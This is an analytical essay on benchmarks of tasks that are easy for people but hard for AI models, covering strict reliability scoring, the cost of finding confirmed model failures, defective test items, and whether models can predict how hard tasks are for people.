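The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, so the formula predicts strict scores between 52% and 72%. Their actual strict scores were between 80.5% and 92.4%. The formula's predictions are too low because errors cluster in the same families. For example, a model that answers 100 families and gets 32 of the 1,600 answers wrong has a single-try accuracy of 98%. It passes only 68 families if every error falls in a different family, but 98 if all the errors fall in the same two.

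GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Comparing the two shows how tightly its errors cluster. Google ran each prompt six times, which gives 15 ways to choose four tries. One wrong answer is included in ten of them, so a prompt answered correctly five times out of six should get a third of the credit. The exam evidently gives this kind of partial credit, because 92.4% of 136 families isn't a whole number.

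Any error in a family therefore removes at least two thirds of that family's credit. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families, so all its errors must fall within 11 to 15 of the 136 families. If its single-try score is an average over all six tries, it gave about 72 wrong answers, or five to seven out of 24 per affected family.

On any one try, Astra got about one question in 45 wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that the best model fails one in thirteen easy questions, but this confuses questions with families.

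### Which models were reliable, and where they went wrong

GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on the strict measure, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 73.7%, although it did better than any other model with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models work out unfamiliar games.

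With only 136 families, a strict score near 90% could be off by four or five percentage points in either direction, so small differences between neighboring models on the leaderboard mean little. Kelly and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times and recalculating the scores. They were right to redraw families rather than individual questions, because the four variants of a question are not independent evidence.

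Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that the two largest kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The exam has more image prompts than text prompts (316 compared with 228), which accounts for some of the imbalance. But each image prompt was also about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as each text prompt, or more if some of the remaining errors also came from image prompts.

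More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This is probably because a model can use extra reasoning to recheck a sum or a rule, but if it has misperceived the picture, it will reason from a wrong description. Similarly, in GenOlympiad, having a language model reason first didn't help with spatial prompts. The amount of reasoning still affects the overall scores, so the ranking could change if companies adjust their models' reasoning settings.

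### Whether an occasional lapse is a failure

The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the measure, which requires a model to succeed at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the lenient and strict scores the Family Reliability Gap, and interpret it as the distance between having an ability and using it consistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model.

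On that reading, the best models can do every task in the exam. If a "task that AI fails" means one that a model gets wrong every time, as most models did with the car wash question, Humanity's First Exam has none left for its top five models.

But the lenient score makes models look more capable than they are. A model that can't tell whether there are four mugs or five, and guesses each time, has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries. Succeeding once is weak evidence of an ability when a question has only a few plausible answers, as questions about counts, colors and directions usually do.

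Astra's errors also seem to be concentrated in particular families. It got roughly nine in ten families right on every try and was wrong on 20% to 27% of the answers in the other 11 to 15. Those families are real weak spots, and a single run would have missed many of the errors in them. It seems reasonable to count them as milder failures if the error rate appears next to the claim, as in "Astra gets this wrong one time in four". Saying only "Astra fails this" would wrongly suggest that it fails consistently.

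Whether the milder kind matters depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a photo can look again if the answer seems strange. In an automated process, nobody may be checking, and small error rates compound over many steps. Kelly and colleagues cite automated work as one reason for measuring reliability, though the exam tests only single questions and answers.

Some of the inconsistency may come from ambiguous questions. When a question has two defensible answers, a model may give one on some tries and the other on the rest, which is what the Family Reliability Gap measures. The lenient scores make it unlikely that many answer keys are plainly wrong, since the best models would then never have matched them, but the scores don't rule out ambiguity. For example, the mug question asks about mugs "in the forefront", and people could disagree about whether that includes a mug in the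 middle of a picture.

One of the paper's research questions is how model errors compare with human difficulty. If Astra mostly fails seeds that one of the four raters also missed, the questions are probably ambiguous or harder than they look. If it mostly fails seeds that all four raters got right, Astra has a weakness that people don't share. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, so the comparison has to be made question by question.

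### What a human score on the same terms would need

On a single try, all five leading models were more accurate than the raters. The comparison is rough, because the models' scores include the variants and nobody knows how hard the raters tried, but the result is strange for an exam about tasks that people find easy. Any argument that people do better has to be based on consistency, and testing that requires a strict human score.

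The raters' single attempts leave a very wide range for the human strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. If their errors were independent and the variants were as easy as the seeds, an average rater would get all 16 right about 21% of the time, not much better than the weakest model. If each rater instead always passed or always failed a given family, the strict score would be 90.8%, an upper limit slightly below Astra's 92.4%.

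Finding out where people fall in that range requires the same person to answer each of the four variants several times. Pooled results, like those of the car wash survey, aren't enough.

Older data can't settle this either. In ReliabilityBench, a test from 2024, 189 people in the United States and Britain answered questions on subjects such as simple arithmetic and geography. The test has 27 wordings of each question for models. But *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that the data include no information about individual participants. None of ReliabilityBench's 401 questions contains an image, so the test also doesn't cover image questions, where models now make most of their mistakes.

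Repeating a question also tests people and models differently, because a model starts each try with no memory of the last one, while a person who has just counted four mugs will say "four" again without looking. That would make people seem more consistent than they are, whether their first answer was right or wrong. Researchers could wait several weeks between tries or replace the repeats with new variants of the question.

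The whole exam would take each person about 12 hours, at 20 seconds for each of its 2,176 answers, and tired people make mistakes unrelated to the questions. It would be better to give each person a few families, pay for accuracy and let people check their work, since the models can use extra reasoning. The participants should also be different from the raters who helped select the seeds. Most people would probably still score below 100%, so it's unfair to treat every model score below 100% as a gap between AI and people.

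### The contest for new failures

Google published 112 of the prompts and is keeping the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them. Chizhov and colleagues could audit HellaSwag because its questions were public, but outsiders can check only about a fifth of this exam for ambiguous questions. The top models on the leaderboard make errors in 15 families or fewer, so a few bad questions would noticeably affect their results.

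Google's Kaggle contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong runs until December 15, 2026. Winning entries may help shape future versions of the exam. Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise rather than cash.

The contest has many people search deliberately for failures instead of relying on posts that happened to go viral, and participants may try kinds of questions that the researchers never thought of. Its results will depend on how it treats luck. If a model gets a question right 99% of the time, anyone who asks it 69 times has an even chance of seeing a mistake, and a screenshot of that mistake looks the same as a screenshot of one the model always makes. Entries therefore need repeated runs as well as a human check. A record of the questions that participants discarded would also help estimate how hard each failure was to find.

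## What a confirmed failure costs, and how automation changes it

A confirmed task costs more than it took to write, because the search also has to pay for the candidates that models solved and for those that turned out to be defective. The total depends on four quantities:

- c is the cost of making one candidate and running the models on it.
- h is the cost of having people check one apparent failure.
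- f is the models' failure rate on sound candidates.
- d is the share of all candidates that are defective.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 candidates at 5 cents each, a human check costs $30, 2% of the candidates are defective, and models fail 1% of the sound ones. Then 200 candidates are defective, and models fail 98 of the 9,800 sound ones. If every defective candidate also looks like a failure, people must check 298 candidates. The checks cost $8,940 and the candidates $500, so each of the 98 confirmed tasks costs about $96.

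In general, real failures make up a share (1 − d)f of the candidates, and people check those plus the defective share d. Dividing the average spending per candidate by the share that ends up confirmed gives:

cost per confirmed task = c / ((1 − d)f) + h((1 − d)f + d) / ((1 − d)f)

The same formula can be rearranged to show where the money goes:

cost per confirmed task = h + (c + h × d) / ((1 − d)f)

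The h on its own is the cost of checking the confirmed task, and the fraction is the cost of searching for it. Each candidate costs c to make and run, plus an average of h × d for checks wasted on defects. In the example, these costs are 5 cents and 60 cents, so checking defects costs twelve times as much as making and running candidates.

The table uses the same illustrative prices and 2% defects, except where a column says otherwise.

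| Failure rate | Cost per confirmed task | Real share of apparent failures | Cost if c falls to 0.5 cents | Cost if defects fall to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $33 | 91% | $33 | $31 |
| 1% | $96 | 33% | $92 | $41 |
| 0.1% | $693 | 5% | $647 | $140 |

Replacing human writers with a program saves a lot of money. At a failure rate of 1%, a confirmed task would cost about $1,112 if people wrote the candidates for $10 each, compared with $96 if the program generated them. The program's candidates are already so cheap that lowering their cost further barely helps, so it is better to spend money on removing defects.

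Using one human check for a whole generator can save even more money. Suppose people try 20 puzzles from a generator for $600, and the generator then produces 1,000 puzzles that models fail. The human check costs 60 cents per failure instead of hundreds of dollars. This only works if the generator's rule guarantees that nearly all the answers are correct. If models fail 0.1% of valid puzzles and 2% of all puzzles are defective, about 95% of the apparent failures would come from defective puzzles, and nobody would be checking them individually. The 1,000 puzzles may also all show the same weakness.

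### Defects pile up as models improve

When the failure rate drops below the defect rate, most apparent failures come from defects in the test. This can happen even with a well-made test. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a program that regularly writes new questions about pictures, and manual checks found 96.06% of its answers correct. If models failed 1% of the sound questions in such a test, only about one in five apparent failures would be real.

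For example, *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical exam questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. It reproduces three of them, and all three are defective. One refers to a figure that is missing from the dataset. Another has two options that are cut off, and its keyed answer is to check the pulse, while every model chose to assess the situation and call for help. In the third, the correct option is garbled. The researchers picked these three to illustrate patterns, and no clinician reviewed the full list, so it is unknown how many of the 107 are defective.

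In all three, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, which the paper treats as a sign of a possible defect. Checking for that pattern takes almost no work and could reduce the number of defects that reach people. But it's a risky filter for tasks that people find easy, because models also give the same wrong answer when they share a real weakness, as most did on the car wash question.

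Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes answers marked wrong that may or may not reveal a weakness in the models. The company tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each of its questions about pictures. One question is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. The official answer is that they would fit in the gaps, but every model answered no every time. Another is which side of a painting a traveler entered from. The official answer is the bottom edge, while all three models answered the lower-left side, which could be nearly the same place. The models were equally consistent on both questions, so their answers alone don't show which one exposes a weakness.

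Keeping only the tasks that models fail likewise collects tasks with hidden difficulty for people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People got 78.8% right on average, but their score was 84.6% on the problems that at least three quarters of the models solved and only 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed.

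Expert tests have the same problem. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. Filtering is unlikely to be the only cause, since answers to such specialized questions are also hard to get right.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every defective candidate looks like a failure. A candidate with a wrong answer key nearly always does, unless the model makes the same mistake. But when a question has two defensible answers, the model may happen to give the one in the key, as it could on HellaSwag's lacrosse question. If only half of the defective candidates looked like failures, the cost at a failure rate of 0.1% would fall from $693 to $387. But the other half would remain in the pool, scored as correct answers,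 and make the models look slightly better than they are.

It also treats the failure rate and the defect rate as independent. A program that rewrites questions until a model fails can raise both rates, so it can produce more apparent failures per dollar without finding more real ones.

Trying each candidate more times raises both the failure rate and c. With 20 tries per question, Google counted rare lapses that a single try would usually miss, but these extra failures are milder. Two searches are comparable only if they use the same number of tries and the same rule for what counts as a failure.

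Running the models can also be expensive. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, or about $470 per game. At that price, c could easily exceed the cost of the human check, so for long interactive tasks, cheaper model runs would help much more than they do in the table.

Finally, the formula counts tasks, but researchers usually want to know about the different weaknesses behind the failures. They may learn little more from a hundred confirmed tasks that all require the AI system to count than from ten.

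### What people cost

The price of a human check depends mostly on what people have to do. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test whose questions have several correct options, paid five crowd workers 1.2 cents each to judge whether a question was clearly written, for a total of 6 cents per question. To verify the answers, it hired experienced annotators at $35 an hour or more, and at least two reviewed each question. If each review took three minutes, two reviews would cost at least $3.50.

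Having untrained people solve unfamiliar puzzles costs even more. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report 515 sessions of 90 minutes, each with base pay of $115 to $150. Participants tried 1,848 test pairs, each made up of a grid to complete and its solution. Base pay therefore came to $32 to $42 per pair, close to the $30 in the worked example. The $5 bonuses for solved tasks added at most about $22 per pair. People made about seven attempts at each pair, so each attempt cost roughly $4 to $6 in base pay.

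For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid 458 people about $130 each, or about $441 for each of the 135 finished games. This assumes that each person came only once. In the tests for ARC-AGI-2, 407 people attended 515 sessions, so some evidently came back. If some ARC-AGI-3 participants did too, the true figure is higher.

The tenfold difference between these figures overstates how much the cost of confirming a task rose, because they were calculated differently. The ARC-AGI-2 figure divides the pay by everything people tried, including many pairs that the makers later dropped, while the ARC-AGI-3 figure divides it by only the games that survived. People tried 414 candidate games, so the pay per candidate was about $144, roughly four times the figure for a pair. Most of that difference comes from longer playing time. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes for a game, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, and 2.3 minutes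 for a pair.

Neither figure measures how rare failures were. At launch, the best models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, so models would have failed almost any game the studio made. The money spent on the panel went mainly to finding out which games people could finish. In the formula's terms, the failure rate was close to 100% and most candidates had some fault, often a difficulty that the developers had missed. The figures also leave out the developers' salaries and the cost of the testing center and the staff.

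### What automated generation costs

Published costs for writing test questions automatically vary by a factor of more than 10,000. *OKBench* (2025) turns the day's news into multiple-choice questions, and *A2RBench* (2026) generates abstract puzzles and the code that checks them. *FinInteract* (2026) has models write ambiguous questions about companies' financial filings, while *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) works through the chapters of five books. *EternalMath* (2026) turns theorems from new research into problems, and *AutoSciBench* (2026) has models write data-analysis tasks in biology, materials science and medical imaging.

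| Test | Generation cost per question |
|---|---|
| *OKBench* | 0.2 cents |
| *MMBench-Live* | 0.5 cents |
| *A2RBench* | 19 cents for a new puzzle, 0.5 cents for a variation |
| *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | 28 cents |
| *FinInteract* | 31 cents |
| *EternalMath* | under $10 |
| *AutoSciBench* | $22 to $114 |

These prices are per question, and most of the questions aren't meant to be easy for people. None of the prices includes testing every question on a human panel. *FinInteract*'s price, for example, leaves out the labor of the people who spot-checked 10% to 20% of its questions. The closest figure to a price per failure is roughly $3 for each of GPT-4o's unchecked failures in Automated Capability Discovery.

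The price per question can also be a poor guide to the price per failure. In *AutoSciBench*, questions written by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $35 each on average across the three fields, and the models that tried them got 33.8% wrong. Questions written by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $112 each, and the models got 24.6% wrong. Each wrong answer cost roughly $104 with Claude's questions and $455 with GPT's, a more than fourfold difference, although the questions themselves differed only about threefold in price. Most of the money went to writing the code for a task and solving it, so generation is cheap only when the questions are simple to produce.

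Few projects publish how many candidates they discard, and those that do usually discard them for reasons other than a model solving them. *FinInteract* accepted about 11.3% of the passages it tried, because most didn't support a genuinely ambiguous question. Each rejected passage cost only 2 cents, but the rejections helped raise the cost of an accepted question to 31 cents. The generator that worked through books had a far higher yield, keeping 1,854 tasks and discarding 151, but neither project's yield measures how often models failed.

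Cost comparisons with human-made tests are often not like for like. *A2RBench* estimates that an ARC puzzle designed by hand costs $25 to $50, based on 30 to 60 minutes of design time, but the price it gives for its own tasks covers only model calls. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares its synthetic tasks with GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Generating at least 2,150 synthetic tasks cost under $1,000, or less than 47 cents each, while the paper estimates that GDPval's 1,320 tasks cost $566,296, or about $429 each.

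That estimate covers five reviews per task, each taking 109 minutes and paid at the occupation's normal wage. The paper reports low to medium confidence in the estimate and says the true cost was probably higher. The nearly thousandfold gap is therefore mostly the cost of expert review, which the synthetic tasks did not receive. With the same five reviews, they would cost about as much as GDPval's tasks.

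### How models overtook SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a set of trick questions written by people, shows how quickly the failure rate can fall on one kind of task. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, each with six options. A model's score is its average over five runs. When the test came out in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, while nine people averaged 83.7%.

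By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on September 8, 2026, both above the human average. Companies have released stronger models since. The SimpleBench website used to describe the benchmark as the place where everyday human reasoning "Still Surpasses" frontier models, and it now shows those two words crossed out.

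The human average is rough. Nine people answered 25 questions each, giving 225 answers for 213 questions, so most questions had only one human answer. The margin of error is at least five percentage points, so chance could explain Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead but not the disappearance of a 42-point gap.

Writing more questions like these now takes more work. If models fail new questions at the same rate as the old ones, a writer in 2024 needed on average fewer than two sound drafts to find one that o1-preview got wrong on a given try. With Fable 5.1, the writer would need seven or eight. Some of the remaining errors are probably on defective questions or questions that people also miss, so the true number is probably higher.

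The sooner AI systems solve such a test, the more it costs per month of use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that tests intended to stay difficult for years now reach saturation within months. A game that cost $441 in participants' pay and stayed difficult for six months cost about $73 per month of use. A task that is cheaper to make may cost more per month if the next model solves it.

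### Does automation change the trend?

An optimistic view is that automation makes failures cheaper to find even as models improve. A more modest view is that it lowers the cost once, after which the cost climbs as before. A more skeptical view is that automation mainly hides the rising cost, because researchers report cheap questions and count defects or near-copies as failures.

Software testing has a longer record of the same problem. Programmers find many bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which crash it. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) notes that the more fuzzing a program has had, the fewer bugs turn up and the more resources each one takes to find. *UltraFuzz* (2020) cites an empirical law, proposed by Böhme and colleagues in 2020, that twice as many machines find the same bugs twice as fast, but finding steadily more bugs in the same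 time takes exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines reveals ten more bugs, the next ten require doubling them again. Fuzzing in *UltraFuzz*'s own experiments sped up more than the law predicts, so the law may not hold when machines coordinate well.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery of security flaws with a power law, which can be written as:

discoveries per month = C / t^α

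Here t is the number of months spent searching, C is the starting rate, and α determines how quickly the rate declines. If C is 100 and α is 1, the search finds 100 flaws in the first month and ten in the tenth. Doubling C gives 200 and 20, which is more in every month but still a tenfold decline. Keeping C at 100 and lowering α to 0.5 gives 100 and about 32. A faster tool raises C, whereas a tool that keeps introducing new kinds of search may lower α. In the paper's scenarios, more creative approaches eventually find more flaws even if they start more slowly.

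Two things would make the decline steeper for AI models than for ordinary software. A fuzzer can work on the same version of a program for months, while AI companies replace their models and, in doing so, remove failures that nobody had found yet. Companies can also train on a published generator's output, which makes the failures it finds disappear sooner.

The cost formula mostly supports the modest view. Automation lowers c, but the cost of the search still doubles whenever the failure rate halves. If each candidate costs $10, a confirmed task costs about $84 at a failure rate of 20% and about $10,800 at 0.1%. If each candidate costs 5 cents, those costs fall to $33 and $693.

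A new kind of task can reverse this by raising the failure rate again. In the visual test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task and solved nine of the 85 questions. At that failure rate of 89%, the formula gives a cost of about $31 per confirmed task, nearly all of it for the human check. Switching to a kind of task like this from one that models now rarely fail saves more money than making generation free would.

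But people came up with the ideas behind that test, and its programs only produced the instances. The systems that come closest to automating ideas, such as GenOlympiad's agent, started from failures that people had already collected. None of them has shown that it can keep finding new kinds of easy task as fast as models master the old ones. A stronger model might reverse this by being much better at inventing such tasks, but there is little evidence for that so far.

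The suspicious view is right about most published prices, which usually leave out the cost of human checks and are rarely reported with the number of candidate tasks that models solved. It is less convincing about the search itself, because models really did fail at rope tangles and ARC-AGI-3 games when these appeared, and people had tried both. There is no series of measurements over time, so a falling price could have any of the three explanations.

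### A fixed-budget index

Repeating the same search on each new generation of models would provide that series. One workable design would be:

1. Freeze the searcher. Use one open-weight language model, which anyone can keep a copy of, with the same instructions, topics and settings every time.
2. Fix the budget in units of work, such as 20,000 new candidates and 200 human checks per round. Prices fall, so a budget in dollars would buy a bigger search every year.
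3. Fix the definition of failure. For example, the best public model must get a candidate wrong on at least three of four tries at its default settings.
4. Draw the 200 checks at random from the apparent failures. Give each to ten new people, and confirm it if the answer is sound and at least eight of them solve it.
5. Publish the estimated number of confirmed tasks per 1,000 candidates, the share of defects, and the number of distinct weaknesses. Keep the candidates private.
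6. Run an older model on each new batch as well. If its result changes, the batches differ in difficulty and the comparison needs correcting.

With a 1% failure rate and a 2% defect rate, a round would produce about 596 apparent failures. If people checked 200 of them, about 66 would be real, which implies 196 in the whole batch, or nearly ten per 1,000 candidates, with a range of about 160 to 240. If the failure rate later fell to 0.1%, people would confirm about nine of 200, which implies about 20 in the batch, with a range of roughly 10 to 35. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough to detect a tenfold change. At the earlier prices, each round would cost about $7,000, plus the cost of repeating the runs and testing the older model.

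A frozen search can't show whether automation is improving, so the index needs a second search that has the same budget but can use the newest methods. If the frozen search finds fewer failures each year while the second finds about as many as before, better methods are offsetting the improvement in models. If both find fewer, the failures they can detect are getting rarer. If the second search finds more each year, automation has reversed the trend, at least for the kinds of task it covers.

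Even then, a decline has two possible explanations, as *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* points out for security flaws. The remaining failures may be harder to find, or the searcher may be good at finding only some kinds. For example, a language model that writes everyday questions would probably never have drawn a tangle of ropes. A useful check on both searches would be to pay a new group of people each year to spend a fixed number of hours inventing tasks by hand. Any new kind of failure they found quickly would be one the programs had missed.

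## Whether generated tasks must be tested on people

Testing tasks on people is often the most expensive part of validating them, so test makers have good reason to do less of it. They can test every task, test a sample from each generator, use a model to predict what people will find hard, or trust the designer's judgment.

### The best case for each policy

Testing every task on people is the only way to avoid assumptions about what makes a task hard, and designers do misjudge this. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a program to stack boxes and cans into small structures. In one task, people counted all the objects, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the others, and got 82.1% right. In another, they saw a structure from two sides and counted the objects visible from one side but not the other. They got only about 46% right, though this task doesn't sound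 much harder.

Testing a sample is much cheaper than testing every task, and it makes sense when a program produces the tasks, because they all follow one rule. If people can solve 60 random word problems about apples, the next thousand are probably no harder.

A model can predict in seconds how hard a task will be for people. Exam boards also want such predictions, because they normally learn how hard a new question is by trying it on real candidates, which can take months (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*). Most research on predicting human difficulty therefore uses exam questions.

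Relying on designers to judge whether their tasks are easy is free, and paying ten people to count steaming mugs may seem wasteful. Quiz writers seem to judge difficulty fairly well. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, took questions from a quiz website that labels them beginner, confirmed or expert. In a pilot study, people's accuracy fell gradually as the labelled difficulty rose. Designers can also estimate how people will do on a task from their scores on a harder one. *EasyARC* (2025) reports no human scores for its simplified ARC-style puzzles, but it predicts that people would do better on them than the 73% to 77% they averaged on ARC. That is plausible, but designers already know the rule behind each puzzle, which makes it look easier to them than it is for a newcomer.

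### Asking a model what people find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. They compared the ratings with difficulty measured on real test-takers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Averaging GPT-5's ratings over several prompts, some of which told it to play a weak, average or strong student, raised its correlation to 0.47.

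Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found similar results with 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam. Ten models had correlations between 0.10 and 0.37, even with the best prompt for each. The models had to work from written descriptions of any pictures, which probably made them less accurate.

To see what such correlations are worth, suppose a test maker keeps the half of a set that a model predicts to be easiest for people. If predicted and actual difficulty follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the share of the kept tasks that really belong in the easier half is:

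share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The arcsine is in radians. The share is 59% when r is 0.28 and 66% when r is 0.47, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

All ten models in the Brazilian study also underestimated how hard the questions were for people. OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points too low on a ten-point scale. A filter that relied on these ratings would accept hard questions as easy ones. Adding a constant to the ratings can correct their average but not their ranking of the questions. Brant and colleagues recommend using models to screen questions rather than to make the final decision.

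More capable models may be worse at judging how hard a question is for people. Wang and colleagues had models sort 1,443 reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best among the language models, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on questions of known difficulty, scored 0.625. But this training requires human results for about a thousand similar questions, which the maker of a new kind of task won't have.

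### Simulating a classroom

The best predictions come from having a model play the students instead of rating the questions. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, did this with 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national test of American students:

1. They told a model to answer as a student of a given grade and one of four ability levels, and sometimes gave the student a name.
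2. They repeated this for a whole class, with 25% of students at the lowest level, 35% at the next, 25% at the third and 15% at the top.
3. They counted how many simulated students got each question right and compared that share with the real one.

The correlations reached 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth. At 0.82, the formula gives a share of 81%, which would make a useful filter. But the questions and the real success rates are on a public website, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

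Models that were worse at mathematics made better simulated classes, probably because their mistakes looked more like students' mistakes. Strong models have trouble imitating weak students. When Li and colleagues told their models to do so, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

These results also come from ordinary exam questions, few of which are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Li and colleagues found that, depending on the exam, only 0% to 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people were ones that most of their models got wrong. A predictor could misjudge every one of these questions and still have a high correlation overall.

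A model that simulates a class of students is likely to overestimate the difficulty of questions that people find easy but the model fails. For example, if the model can't see which mugs are steaming, most of its simulated students will miscount them too, and the question will seem hard for people.

### Whether models and people struggle with the same tasks

Another way to predict how hard people will find a task is to look at how well models do on it. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average marks of Vietnamese students on 18 school-leaving exams with the marks of eight models. It found no detectable relationship between which exams were hard for students and which were hard for models. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant. Students did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out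 of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it.

With 18 exams, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate agreement. Nguyen and colleagues respond that they found a correlation of 0.86 between Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 on the same exams, but this only shows that 18 exams can detect strong agreement. An exam's average mark also depends on which students chose the subject. And the two best models got full marks on eight of the exams, so their marks can't rank those eight by difficulty.

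*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much. The researchers gave 100 puzzles from five families to people and three models, and measured difficulty by how long people took and how long the models' reasoning was. Within a family, puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32.

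The reversal happened because the puzzle families ranked differently for people and models. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest but needed the least reasoning from every model, while mazes took people less time than average but needed the most reasoning from models. So the amount of reasoning a model uses may help to order one generator's puzzles by how hard people find them, but it can't show which generator makes puzzles that people find easy.

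Even within one kind of puzzle, difficulty for people and difficulty for models can be only weakly related. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 for word puzzles. *CREATE* (2026) tested people and 11 models on 80 picture puzzles about word associations. People solved 26 that every model missed, and models solved nine that no participant did. Participants' difficulty ratings correlated much more strongly with how many people solved each puzzle (−0.76) than with how many models did (−0.33). Ratings from people may therefore be a better cheap filter than models' results, at least if the raters have tried the puzzles.

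### Simulated participants in other research

Social scientists have also tried using models in place of participants, mostly to study opinions and judgments. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models replaced people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

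Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found that the match between simulated and human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on defensible choices such as the model and its settings. A researcher without human data could not tell which choices were best. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, conclude that researchers must validate models against people for every new application. For a new kind of task, this would require the same human panel that the simulation was supposed to replace.

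### What a panel can show

A panel's result is an estimate of the true success rate, and it is rough when the panel is small. The table shows a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates that fit it reasonably well.

| People who succeeded | Plausible success rate in the population |
|---|---|
| 2 of 14 | 2–43% |
| 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| 35 of 35 | 90–100% |
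| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |

The game bp35 met ARC-AGI-3's two-solver rule with two successes out of 14. This shows that people can win the game, but the share who can might be as low as one in 50 or as high as two in five. Even when ten out of ten people tested succeed at a task, three in ten people in general might be unable to do it.

It takes fewer people to show that most people can do a task. Six successes out of six, eight out of nine or ten out of 12 each put the bottom of the estimated range for the success rate above 50%. But the researchers have to choose the panel's size in advance. If they keep adding people until the result looks good, the calculated range will be too narrow.

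The calculation also assumes that the panel is a random sample of the people the claim is about. Rim and colleagues' panel consisted of NVIDIA employees who label data for a living. They may be more practiced at such tasks than the general public, so their 82.1% doesn't show how well most adults would do.

The wrong answers people give can reveal defects in a task. If nine of ten people give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is probably wrong, although a good trick question could produce the same result. If people split between two answers, the question may be ambiguous. If the wrong answers are all different, the task is more likely to be hard. Researchers should therefore record what people answered as well as whether they were right.

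### How a sample can certify a generator

Suppose people can solve every puzzle in a random sample of n puzzles from a generator. With 95% confidence, the share of its puzzles that people can't solve is then below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of puzzles in the sample. It is about 14% for 20 puzzles, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. It applies to everything the generator produces under the same settings, whether a thousand puzzles or a million.

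A low limit can still be misleading if the bad puzzles come from a rare setting. Suppose 2% of the generator's puzzles use a setting that makes them impossible, and models fail 2% of the rest. A random sample of 20 puzzles has a 67% chance of containing no impossible ones, so the generator would probably pass. Yet about half of the puzzles that models fail would be impossible.

Drawing the sample from the puzzles that models failed largely solves this problem. In the example, a sample of five such puzzles would have a 97% chance of including at least one impossible puzzle.

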